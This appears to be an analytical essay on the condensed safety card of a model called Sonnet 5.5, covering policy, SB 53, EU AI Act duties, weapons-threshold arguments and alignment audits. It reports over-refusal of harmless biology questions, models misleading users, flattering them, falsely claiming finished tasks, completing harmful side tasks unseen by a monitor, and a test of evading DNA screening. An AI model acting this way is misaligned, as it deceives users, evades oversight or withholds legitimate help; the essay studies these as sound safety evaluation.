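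Sonnet 5.5 does not appear to meet either condition. A system card counts as a public analysis, and Anthropic had published one for Opus 5.5 six days earlier. Anthropic considers Sonnet 5.5 weaker than Opus 5.5, so it could have released Sonnet 5.5 without a risk analysis and still followed its policy.

The condition for public releases depends only on capability, so it is poorly suited to alignment risk. A model no more capable than Opus 5.5 but much more inclined to deceive people would not meet it. The condition for internal models is based on risk, so it might apply to such a model, but only if Anthropic also used the model in its own work.

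Sonnet 5.5 falls under the policy's periodic reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all the models it offers to the public, with test results and safeguards for each. It may analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Sonnet 5.5 came out too late for the August 2026 report, so it belongs in the next one, which is due by February 2027 and could come almost five months after the model's release. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 5 after 90 days, so the fuller account of a model may come out after most users have moved to its successor.

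Anthropic has been moving toward fewer, deeper assessments since at least October 2024, when it extended the time allowed between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. The shorter interval had led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. It condensed the Sonnet 5.5 card for much the same reason. In the July 2026 update, Anthropic wrote that it aims to hold Risk Reports to "a higher standard of thoroughness and coverage than our system cards".

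The 2024 policy also required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The current policy lets Anthropic judge whether a model is "significantly more capable". According to Anthropic's (2026) online version history, the company refined its approach to analyses of individual models in May, four months before Sonnet 5.5 came out, so it did not have to loosen the policy in September to shorten the card.

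Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic has to bring in an external reviewer only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one, or if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important. Neither Sonnet 5.5 nor Opus 5.5 crosses that research threshold. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, which don't include publishing a system card.

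None of the policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, the area where Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 stronger safeguards than any earlier Sonnet. Any requirement for Anthropic to report on cyber risk therefore comes from the law.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework and California's SB 53

According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for complying with SB 53 (California's law on frontier AI) and other regulations. In it, Anthropic sets out a tiered system for evaluating what its models can do in each category of risk, and explains how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

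SB 53 makes this framework legally binding, unlike the RSP. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for its frontier models. The law leaves much of the detail to the developer. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, praised it for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". If SB 53 covers Sonnet 5.5, how thoroughly it required Anthropic to assess the model depends largely on the commitments in Anthropic's own framework.

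It is not certain that SB 53, the California law in force since 1 January 2026, covers Sonnet 5.5. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Because the threshold is fixed, a model above it legally remains a frontier model even after stronger ones are released.

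Anthropic's Hub summary for Sonnet 5.5 gives no figure for training compute. The model may well be above the threshold, since it performs almost as well as Opus 5.5, but performance is an unreliable guide to compute. A model trained with less compute can gain much of its ability from better training methods or from synthetic data generated by other models, which Anthropic lists among Sonnet 5.5's training material.

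The system cards offer only a weak hint about how Anthropic classifies its models. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card cites both the RSP and the Frontier Compliance Framework as the basis for Anthropic's risk tests, while the opening of the Sonnet 5 summary cites only the RSP. Anthropic may have thought SB 53 did not cover Sonnet 5, or it may just have changed its standard wording over the summer.

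If the law does cover Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic has the same duty to publish even though it has a stronger model. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law as applying to any "new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The only lighter requirement is for smaller companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) describes a shorter report for developers with revenue of less than $500 million a year, and Anthropic's revenue is far above that.

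In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. It meant models that the law doesn't cover, which are not the same group as the models Anthropic calls non-frontier. The law's threshold will not rise automatically as the industry advances. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, writes in *California's SB 53* that the state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the Legislature has to adopt them.

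The report can be short. The law firm ZwillGen lists basic facts that every developer must include, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. The table compares these requirements with what Anthropic published about Sonnet 5.5 in the Hub and in the introduction to its launch post.

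| SB 53 requirement | Published outside the system card |
|---|---|
| The developer's website and a way to contact it | The website, but no contact details in the Hub summary |
| Release date | 28 September 2026 |
| Supported languages | Not in the Hub summary |
| Type of output | Text, including diagrams |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Everyday tasks, fixing bugs, documents, slides and spreadsheets; a link to the Usage Policy |
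| Catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Conclusions on weapons, AI research and alignment; cyber skill comparable to Opus 5's |
| Role of outside evaluators | No mention |
| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, without reference to the framework |

The missing facts would fit in a few lines, and the card may well contain them. SB 53 allows a system card to serve as the report and sets no minimum length. It requires a developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but not to use any. If Anthropic involved none in testing Sonnet 5.5, one sentence saying so could meet that requirement.

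The requirement on risk assessments is more demanding because California defines catastrophe more broadly than the RSP's thresholds do. According to Goodwin, a single incident counts if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The incident could involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definition excludes harm that the model did not materially contribute to and risk from information that is already public.

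A cyber assessment under the framework would therefore belong in the report, although the RSP has no cyber threshold. In its launch post, Anthropic compares Sonnet 5.5's cyber skill with Opus 5's and describes the resulting safeguards. This covers the assessment's conclusion, but a proper summary would also give some idea of how Anthropic reached it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law firm Latham & Watkins describes these reports as "rolling summaries". Anthropic sends its reports to California's Office of Emergency Services and does not have to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they mention Sonnet 5.5 or how detailed they are.

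Anthropic has proposed a rule that might limit how far testing can be condensed. In its recommendations for a transparency law, Anthropic writes that developers should test their models against each of four categories of risk and publish a summary of the results, along with a system card for every release of a covered model and every major new capability. Read literally, this would require some testing of each new model in every category, so a developer could still publish a short card but could not rely entirely on results from a stronger model.

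### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI models on those "with systemic risk". A model has systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as having systemic risk.

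Sonnet 5.5 almost certainly qualifies. It ranked second in the industry at launch, and a model that strong very likely took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones from any developer, so the fact that Anthropic has a slightly better model does not exclude Sonnet 5.5. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, but it would have to persuade the Commission.

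The main safety duties are in Article 55. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) lists adversarial testing, prompt reporting of serious incidents, and protection of the model and its physical infrastructure among them. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, shortly before Sonnet 5.5 came out.

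Constantin links the duty to protect the model to Sonnet 5.5's new filters, which stop users from extracting its hidden reasoning. In August, researchers decoded 315,320 blocks of such reasoning from public records of AI agents at work, using systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They recovered 62 keys to software services and 33 passwords. The filters may help Anthropic meet its duty, but Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity without prescribing this particular protection.

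The Act requires a provider to document its testing for regulators and to give other information to companies that build on the model, but Article 55 does not require it to publish its safety results. The provider must publish one document, a summary of the content used for training, for which the Commission supplies a template. The Hub's paragraph on Sonnet 5.5's training data would not be enough, because it lists only broad types of source, and the template also requires the main websites that the provider collected data from. Anthropic could publish the full summary elsewhere, and this requirement does not affect the length of the system card.

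### The Code of Practice and "similarly safe or safer" models

Providers can use the Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic has signed it. Its safety and security chapter requires providers to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. They must also publish a summary of the report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

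Only the Code, among these texts, has a rule for something like Anthropic's condensed approach. The rule reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, and its provider must have judged its risks acceptable and sent its Model Report to the AI Office.

The provider then compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. The new model must not create a materially different route to harm. Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks may exceed the reference model's by no more than a negligible margin. No known difference in capabilities, behavior or safeguards may give reason to expect more risk.

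A model that passes does not need independent outside evaluation for that risk, and its provider does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. The provider still has to assess the model and report to the AI Office, and cannot assume that the model is safe because a stronger one was.

Opus 5.5 is the obvious reference for Sonnet 5.5, but the match is uneven across the four risks that the Code singles out:

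- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated weapons tests, and "close to" could include slightly higher. It also has narrower biology safeguards. Opus 5 may be a better reference here, because it has the same safeguards and Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is no better at developing new weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** Anthropic rates Sonnet 5.5's skill as comparable to Opus 5's and gave it similar protections to those on its most capable models. Of the four, this looks like the easiest case to make.
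- **Loss of control:** With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Sonnet 5.5 got away with harmful side tasks less often than Opus 5.5. However, Opus 5.5 did better on most measures of misleading behavior, and the Code counts differences in behavior as well as ability.
- **Harmful manipulation:** Anthropic tested how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign. It gives no such result for Sonnet 5.5 in the Hub summary.

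Anthropic has not stated in the Hub or the launch introduction whether it relied on this rule. If it did, the condensed card goes beyond what the Code required it to publish. If it did not, a public summary needs only a high-level account of the risk assessment and the safeguards, which a short card can provide. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic met the testing requirements. Without the exemption, it would generally have needed independent evaluators for Sonnet 5.5 itself. The Model Report held by the AI Office should show whether it used them, or why it did not need to.

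## Weapons and AI research: conclusions drawn from a more capable model

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 falls below its higher thresholds for weapons and AI research mainly because Opus 5.5 does. It also tested Sonnet 5.5 directly, but largely to see where the model ranks among its others. This is a comparison argument: a model must be below a risk threshold because Anthropic tested a more capable one and found it below. Written out in full, it runs:

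1. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 and found it below the thresholds for developing new chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) and for automating research.
2. Sonnet 5.5 is no more capable than Opus 5.5 in the skills that matter for those thresholds.
3. Risk of this kind rises with capability.
4. Therefore Sonnet 5.5 falls below both thresholds too.

In the Transparency Hub, Anthropic does not state the point about risk. It says Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 "on most of our tests", which is slightly too weak to support the argument, because the argument is about the particular skills behind each threshold.

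The argument can still hold if Sonnet 5.5 is better than Opus 5.5 at a relevant skill, as long as its lead is smaller than the distance between Opus 5.5 and the threshold. Anthropic has quantified that distance for AI research. For new weapons it relies on expert judgment, so a small lead is harder to dismiss.

Anthropic made the same argument in its June system card for Sonnet 5, writing that its conclusions about Mythos 5's ability to do AI research "carry over directly" to Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was far behind Mythos 5, so it was unlikely to be ahead on anything important. The gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 is much smaller, at 1.19 points on the capability index. Anthropic does not extend the argument to alignment, because a weaker model can still behave worse.

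### AI research

One of Anthropic's two questions about AI research is whether a model comes close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. To help answer it, Anthropic built a test from real engineering problems that its staff had solved. It expects a model that could stand in for those employees to score about 85%, and reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%.

Sonnet 5.5 would have to beat Opus 5.5 by more than 29 points to reach the 85% mark. Its lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the coding test where it did better than Opus 5.5, is 4.2 points. The two tests use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but no published result suggests a lead near 29 points for Sonnet 5.5. The 85% mark is Anthropic's own estimate and could be too high, but Opus 5.5 would still be 9 points short if the right mark were 65%.

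The Hub has no score for Sonnet 5.5 on this engineering test. A score would be a more direct check than the capability index, which mixes many kinds of skill.

The results for Sonnet 5 show why Anthropic's choice of comparison model matters. Anthropic ran Sonnet 5 on five automated research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a language model. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 4.7 on four of them but beat it at writing a compiler, a program that translates code, by 76.1% to 70.4%. Mythos 5 beat Sonnet 5 on all five, so of the two, only Mythos 5 was a safe upper limit for Sonnet 5 on these tasks. Opus 5.5 is an imperfect upper limit for Sonnet 5.5, as Opus 4.7 was for Sonnet 5, so the conclusion depends mostly on how far Opus 5.5 is from the threshold.

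Anthropic also asks whether AI has lastingly doubled the pace of its progress. That could depend on price as well as skill. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, so a laboratory could run roughly twice as many copies on the same budget. Many slightly weaker assistants might speed up research more than a few stronger ones.

However, Anthropic measures the pace directly and has found no lasting doubling, even though its staff use its strongest models. Extra copies also help less with deciding what to investigate, and Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is clearly stronger than Sonnet 5.5 at work that needs such judgment. Sonnet 5.5 was too new in September to have had much effect on the company's pace, so later measurements will be more informative. Still, this is the stronger of Anthropic's two comparisons, because the distance to the threshold is large and METR, which tested Opus 5.5 independently,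 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

### Known weapons

Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 as meeting CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. Here the supporting comparison is with an earlier model rather than a more capable one. Anthropic already treated Sonnet 5 as meeting CB-1, and Sonnet 5.5 did at least as well as Sonnet 5 on three related tests.

The CB-2 conclusion needs better evidence than the CB-1 one, because a model wrongly placed below a threshold gets too little protection. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-1, it has protected the model more than it needed to.

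Anthropic does not name the three tests in the Hub. They are probably the ones Sonnet 5 took, which the company had already used for several earlier models. The table shows Anthropic's descriptions of those tests and Sonnet 5's scores.

| Test | What it measures | Level Anthropic watches for | Sonnet 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Whether an AI agent can plan a complex virology project; two tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.79 on one task, above 0.80 on the other | Opus 4.7: 0.82 on the first task |
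| Virology questions with images | Specialist knowledge, in multiple-choice form | 0.221, the average for human experts | 0.45 | Opus 4.8: 0.47; Mythos 5: 0.56 |
| DNA order screening | Whether a model can get around the safety checks of companies that make DNA | Some success with all 10 pathogens tested | Some success with 5 of 10 | Not given |

The Hub compares Sonnet 5.5 with other models but doesn't give its scores. Sonnet 5.5 was close to Opus 5.5 on all three tests and matched or exceeded Sonnet 5. If the tests are the same, Sonnet 5.5 scored at least 0.45 on the virology questions, about twice the experts' average. The similarity to Opus 5.5 is not very informative, since recent Claude models tend to score close together on these tests.

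A high score does not prove that a beginner could succeed in practice. Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 5 card that it was not confident that differences in DNA test scores reflect differences in real-world success. Once Anthropic has protected a model as if it meets the CB-1 threshold, its procedures allow a shorter analysis of whether the model does. Readers therefore lose little if the condensed card is brief about that analysis, and they have more reason to want evidence that the protections work.

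All three tests in the table concern biology. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons for Sonnet 5 and relied instead on monitoring and on filters that block the most dangerous chemical content. If Anthropic did the same for Sonnet 5.5, it has little direct evidence about the model's ability to help with chemical weapons.

### New weapons

For CB-2, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with automated evaluations and expert red-teaming. The experts found that it still had the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice. The last weakness is especially relevant because a team that needed a model to replace a specialist would struggle to catch its errors.

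Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5's abilities in this area are similar to or below those of Opus 5, and well below those of Opus 5.5, because Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks. The close scores on the CB-1 tests are compatible with this estimate, since those tests cover known biology, while developing a new weapon would require original research.

The size of the gap is harder to check. The Hub contains no CB-2 test scores for Sonnet 5.5, and the entry for Haiku 5.5 seems to place Sonnet 5.5 above Opus 5 in this area. This doesn't affect the conclusion that Sonnet 5.5 is below CB-2, which only requires it to be no better than Opus 5.5. But Anthropic also used the lower ranking to choose the model's safeguards, where the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 matters.

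### Why Sonnet 5.5 has Opus 5's biological safeguards

Anthropic uses two sets of biological safeguards. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 have automated filters that detect and block attempts to get help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have broader safeguards, which also restrict biology research that people could use for good or harm. Sonnet 5 had the narrower set too, so Constantin described Sonnet 5.5's biological safeguards as unchanged.

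The broader safeguards provide protection in case Anthropic is wrong that a model falls short of CB-2. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it made that judgment "with some uncertainty". It released Fable 5.1 with the broader safeguards, and later did the same with Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 doesn't have them because Anthropic considers it no better than Opus 5 at developing new weapons, and Opus 5 had been available with the narrower safeguards since July.

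Automated tests may not be enough to show which set of safeguards a model needs. On two protein tests that Anthropic reports in the Hub, Opus 5 scored 42.4% at creating new proteins and 48.0% at choosing which designs to try first in a laboratory, compared with 40.4% and 48.2% for Mythos 5. The models' scores are nearly equal, yet Anthropic gave the broader safeguards to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and the narrower ones to Opus 5. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since these are tests of ordinary science and it also considers other evidence. But for Sonnet 5.5, the Hub mentions no human experts who could have supplied such evidence.

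A good argument against using the broader safeguards everywhere is that they block a lot of legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a post on a researcher's blog (bede.im, 2026), describes asking several models about a method of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and a molecular biologist graded its report at 75%. Two models that anyone can download scored 85%, one of them for five cents, so the refusal did not make the information unavailable.

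A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, uses 542 questions written by biologists, on topics ranging from very dangerous to harmless. SecureBio found that Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the questions that a model should refuse. On 29 October, it answered only 37.3% of the harmless or borderline questions. A week later it answered 56.7%, because automated blocks stopped fewer requests.

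Filters that strict would have been a heavy burden on Sonnet 5.5, the free model on claude.ai. The narrower set is reasonable if Sonnet 5.5 is no better than Opus 5 at this kind of research. Publishing both models' CB-2 test scores would let outside experts judge whether that is true.

### How well Anthropic tested Opus 5.5

A mistake about Opus 5.5 would carry over to every model that Anthropic compares with it. If testers failed to elicit Opus 5.5's full capabilities, Anthropic could have underestimated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as well. If each model were tested independently, one result might expose an error in another.

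Anthropic takes precautions against underestimating a model. It ran the catastrophic-risk tests on Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. For Sonnet 5, it reported the highest score any snapshot reached on each automated weapons test.

The result on AI research has outside support from METR, but the Hub mentions no similar confirmation of the CB-2 result. Experts probed Opus 5.5 for help with weapons, but only Anthropic's summary of their findings is public.

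Thresholds can also change after a model is tested against them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to both the AI research threshold and the novel-weapons threshold since the previous report. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic repeated a conclusion about CB-2 that it had reached for Opus 4.8 in May. If Anthropic keeps carrying conclusions from one model to the next, they could depend on a test against an outdated threshold. The Opus 5.5 card avoids this problem because it came out after the August report.

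In Anthropic's favor, testing Sonnet 5.5 the same way would probably not have exposed a mistake about Opus 5.5. If the experts' method was poor at drawing new ideas out of the stronger model, they would have learned little by repeating it on the weaker one. Experts' time is also scarce, and using it on the most capable model gives Anthropic the best chance of noticing that a threshold is close.

This is a good reason to concentrate expert testing on Opus 5.5, but it leaves the result for Sonnet 5.5 uncertain. Modestly underestimating Sonnet 5.5 would not change the AI research conclusion, given the 29-point gap. It could matter for CB-2, where Anthropic has no comparable number and was already somewhat unsure about Mythos 5.1, a model it considers similar to Opus 5.5. Because Sonnet 5.5 has narrower safeguards than Opus 5.5, it has less protection if Anthropic is wrong that it is much weaker.

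### Uneven skills

A model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous skill. The clearest example comes from a test that Anthropic runs with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, with a score for each, but is not told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that score as highly as possible. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people with experience in machine learning and biology.

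On this test, Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at prediction but struggled with design. Sonnet 5 had shown a similar imbalance in June, when it beat 90% of the human participants at prediction but did not reach the top quarter at design.

In another test with Dyno, Anthropic asked models to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Sonnet 5 mostly did better than the two larger Opus models, though not as well as Mythos 5. A smaller model has therefore beaten a larger one at prediction on both of Anthropic's automated CB-2 tests.

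Training data can produce such differences. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and had them predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could do it, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed no sign of being able to. Astra is one of the strongest general models available, so its overall ability would have been a poor predictor of its result on this test.

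Anthropic has a good reply in the case of CB-2. The threshold covers the whole process of developing and using a new weapon, so a model that excels at one step and fails at the next can't replace the specialist a team lacks. Anthropic calls the RNA test a "necessary but not sufficient" sign of the ability to design new biological sequences. Smaller models also seem to fall furthest behind on the harder steps. Sonnet 5 scored 41.3% at choosing which proteins to try in a laboratory, compared with 49.3% for Mythos 5.1, but only 20.2% at creating new proteins, compared with 46.0%.

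The reply is less convincing for a team that already has most of the necessary skills and needs help with only one. A model could speed up such a team without crossing CB-2. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the model might accelerate weapons work by people with existing expertise. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* that the company had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

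A model's strong skill adds less when specialized software already provides it. In Tu's protein test, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as the largest free protein model, so a capable team could get that skill without Claude. This won't be true of every skill, so Anthropic should keep running automated tests on each new model even when it leaves out the human studies.

### Price and wide use

The claim that risk rises with capability assumes that everything else stays the same. But more people can use Sonnet 5.5 than Opus 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5 has narrower biological safeguards.

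Expected harm depends on how many people try to misuse a model, how often they get past its safeguards, and how often the help they receive is enough to cause harm. Capability mainly affects the last factor. Suppose one model is half as likely as another to provide enough help, but ten times as many people try to misuse it. If both models' safeguards fail equally often, the expected harm from the first is five times as high.

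This is a serious concern for known weapons, because CB-1 is about people with ordinary training and perhaps little money. Anthropic assumes that Sonnet 5.5 can help such people and relies on the safeguards to stop them, rather than using the comparison argument to dismiss the concern. But the same filter failure rate does more damage in a widely used model, so Sonnet 5.5's filters arguably need to be better than those of a model with fewer users.

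Wide use matters less for new weapons because CB-2 concerns a well-funded team, which can easily afford the more expensive Opus 5.5. If neither model can replace the specialist the team lacks, lowering the price of one will not make it able to.

The difference in safeguards is a bigger problem for the argument. The broader filters on Opus 5.5 may block research that Sonnet 5.5 would help with, which would make Sonnet 5.5 more useful to a malicious user even though it is less capable. To answer this, Anthropic has to rely on the comparison with Opus 5. If Sonnet 5.5 is no better than a model that was already available with the same filters, releasing it gives a well-funded team little that it could not already get.

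A comparison of capabilities also can't show whether a model will refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how much refusal behavior can change between related models. With the automated filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help getting around DNA screening, unlike the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Its biological abilities had changed much less clearly. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

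The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have protected the public even if the problem had remained. This is somewhat reassuring about Sonnet 5.5, which has the same automated filters as Opus 5, because the filters' results on Opus 5 are useful evidence of how they will work on Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic still has to test Sonnet 5.5 itself to find out what it does when a request gets past them.

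## Alignment and honesty results

Anthropic had to test Sonnet 5.5's alignment directly because a less capable model can behave worse than a more capable one. Any model can flatter a user or claim to have finished a task it abandoned, whereas helping to design a new weapon takes rare skill. On its main alignment test, Anthropic had already found somewhat more misaligned behavior in Sonnet 5 than in two more capable models, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, though less than in Sonnet 4.6, the model Sonnet 5 replaced.

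Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on most of the published measures, and Opus 5.5 did better still on many of them. Both comparisons have exceptions. When pressured to say something false, for example, Sonnet 5.5 gave in more often than Sonnet 5 but less often than Opus 5.5.

### How the automated behavioral audit works

The broadest evidence comes from the automated behavioral audit, which Anthropic calls the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. AI models take the place of human testers, in five steps:

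1. Anthropic prepares a set of scenarios, each describing a situation that might tempt or pressure a model into behaving badly. For Opus 5.5 there were roughly 2,000, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*.
2. An AI model acts out the scenario. It plays the user, writes the instructions that the tested model starts with, and makes up the results of any tools that the model tries to use.
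3. The tested model responds as it would to a real user. The first model adapts to each response, so a session can run for many turns.
4. Another AI model reads the whole session and scores it for each behavior that Anthropic is looking for.
5. Anthropic combines the scores for each behavior and compares them with those of its other models.

Because everything outside the tested model is simulated, Anthropic can safely give the model the chance to delete a company's records or leak a confidential file. Anthropic can also run far more sessions than human testers could conduct or read.

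In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic divides the audit results into groups that include cooperation with misuse, needless unhelpfulness, misleading users, and worrying actions that the model takes on its own initiative. Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most of these areas, but it became slightly easier to lead astray in two ways that a single overall rate of misalignment would have hidden. Testers could do so through harmful standing instructions or through prefill, in which the tester writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

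Anthropic reports in its launch post that Sonnet 5.5 "improves on or matches Sonnet 5 on most measures of alignment". This wording groups improvements with ties, and the remaining measures could include some on which Sonnet 5.5 did worse. The post's introduction does not specify which measures, if any, declined.

Anthropic described the Opus 5.5 results more specifically. That model had the best audit scores of any model to date, and Anthropic found it much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits set for it. Both behaviors matter a great deal for agents, which can delete files and send messages. Anthropic makes no similar claim about Sonnet 5.5 in the introduction to its post on that model, so customers should not assume it is as cautious as Opus 5.5.

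### Misleading behavior in simulated sessions

Anthropic published more detail on how often Sonnet 5.5 misleads people. It ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including lying to the user, flattering them or agreeing too readily, claiming to have finished a task that was not done, and dodging questions on sensitive topics.

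The sessions probably come from the automated behavioral audit, because misleading users was the third part of that audit in the Sonnet 5 card, and the Sonnet 5.5 results are also in the third part of their section. If Anthropic used about 2,000 scenarios, as it did for Opus 5.5, it would have run each one about twice.

Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight behaviors, and Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of them. So Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, is more likely to mislead its users than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for complex work, but less likely than Sonnet 5, which it replaced.

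These results are useful for ranking models but not for estimating how often Sonnet 5.5 will mislead users. Anthropic explains that the reviewing model scores every behavior in every session, including sessions where the behavior is unlikely to come up. For example, it scores whether a model falsely claimed to have finished a task even in sessions where the model wasn't given one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose only 400 of the 4,100 sessions give a model a real opportunity to claim unfinished work as done, and it does so in 40 of them. Its rate is about 1% of all sessions but 10% of those 400. If another model does so in 20 sessions, its rates are about 0.5% and 5%. Both measures correctly show that the second model misbehaves half as often, but anyone who read the 1% as a forecast would greatly underestimate how often the first model misbehaves when it has the opportunity.

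The scenarios create a similar problem because Anthropic designs them to bring out bad behavior, which makes misconduct more common in the audit than in ordinary use. The two effects skew the results in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

Sonnet 5.5 did not improve on the eighth behavior, which was dodging questions about sensitive political or social topics or answering them too cautiously. It did this about as often as Sonnet 5 and slightly more often than most recent Claude models. This behavior is less serious than lying, but it can leave a user thinking that a question has no good answer when it does.

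The audit suggests that Sonnet 5.5 has not become more direct, though it has clearly become more consistent. On its separate test of political even-handedness, Anthropic found that the model refused requests less often than Sonnet 5 did. Without added instructions, it also gave answers of similar quality to both sides in 97.9% of paired requests, up from 86.2%. These results are compatible with the audit because a model can treat both sides equally by being equally cautious with each, and it can answer a question rather than refuse and still say very little.

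### The four other honesty tests

Anthropic also ran four tests that each isolate one form of honesty. The table shows Sonnet 5.5's results on these tests and in the simulated sessions.

| Test | Compared with Sonnet 5 | Compared with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight misleading behaviors | Better on seven, similar on one | Worse on most |
| Factual questions, right answers weighed against wrong ones | Better | Worse; below all the other Claude models tested except Sonnet 5 |
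| Sticking to its beliefs under pressure | Worse | Better |
| Using an available answer without saying so | Better | Slightly better |
| Admitting hidden code changes | Better | About the same |

Testing either earlier model would not have been a good substitute for testing Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 was less factually accurate than Opus 5.5 but handled pressure better.

**Factual questions.** Anthropic asked the model questions on 41 subjects, without letting it look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 got more right than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong. Anthropic says an honest model should admit when it doesn't know an answer instead of guessing.

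By that standard, Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5, even though its overall score was better. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones to the same questions, so it must have declined fewer. With more wrong answers and fewer declined questions, it must have guessed more often when it lacked the right answer.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that out of 100 questions Sonnet 5 gets 50 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, while Sonnet 5.5 gets 60 right, gets 22 wrong and declines 18. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives Sonnet 5.5 the better score, 38 to 30. But of the questions each model did not answer correctly, Sonnet 5 gave a wrong answer to 20 of 50 (40%) and Sonnet 5.5 to 22 of 40 (55%). The direction of the change follows from Anthropic's description of the results.

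The more important measure depends on whether the user can check the answers. Users who check every answer benefit from a model that can answer more questions correctly. A model that usually guesses when it lacks the answer is riskier for users who can't check, because its guesses look like its other answers. This problem should be smaller when the model can search the web.

**Honesty under pressure.** MASK tests whether a model will say something false when a user or its instructions pressure it to. Such a test must first establish what the model believes, usually by asking it neutrally, to distinguish lying from being wrong. A model fails if it knowingly abandons a correct belief, but not if it sincerely repeats a mistake.

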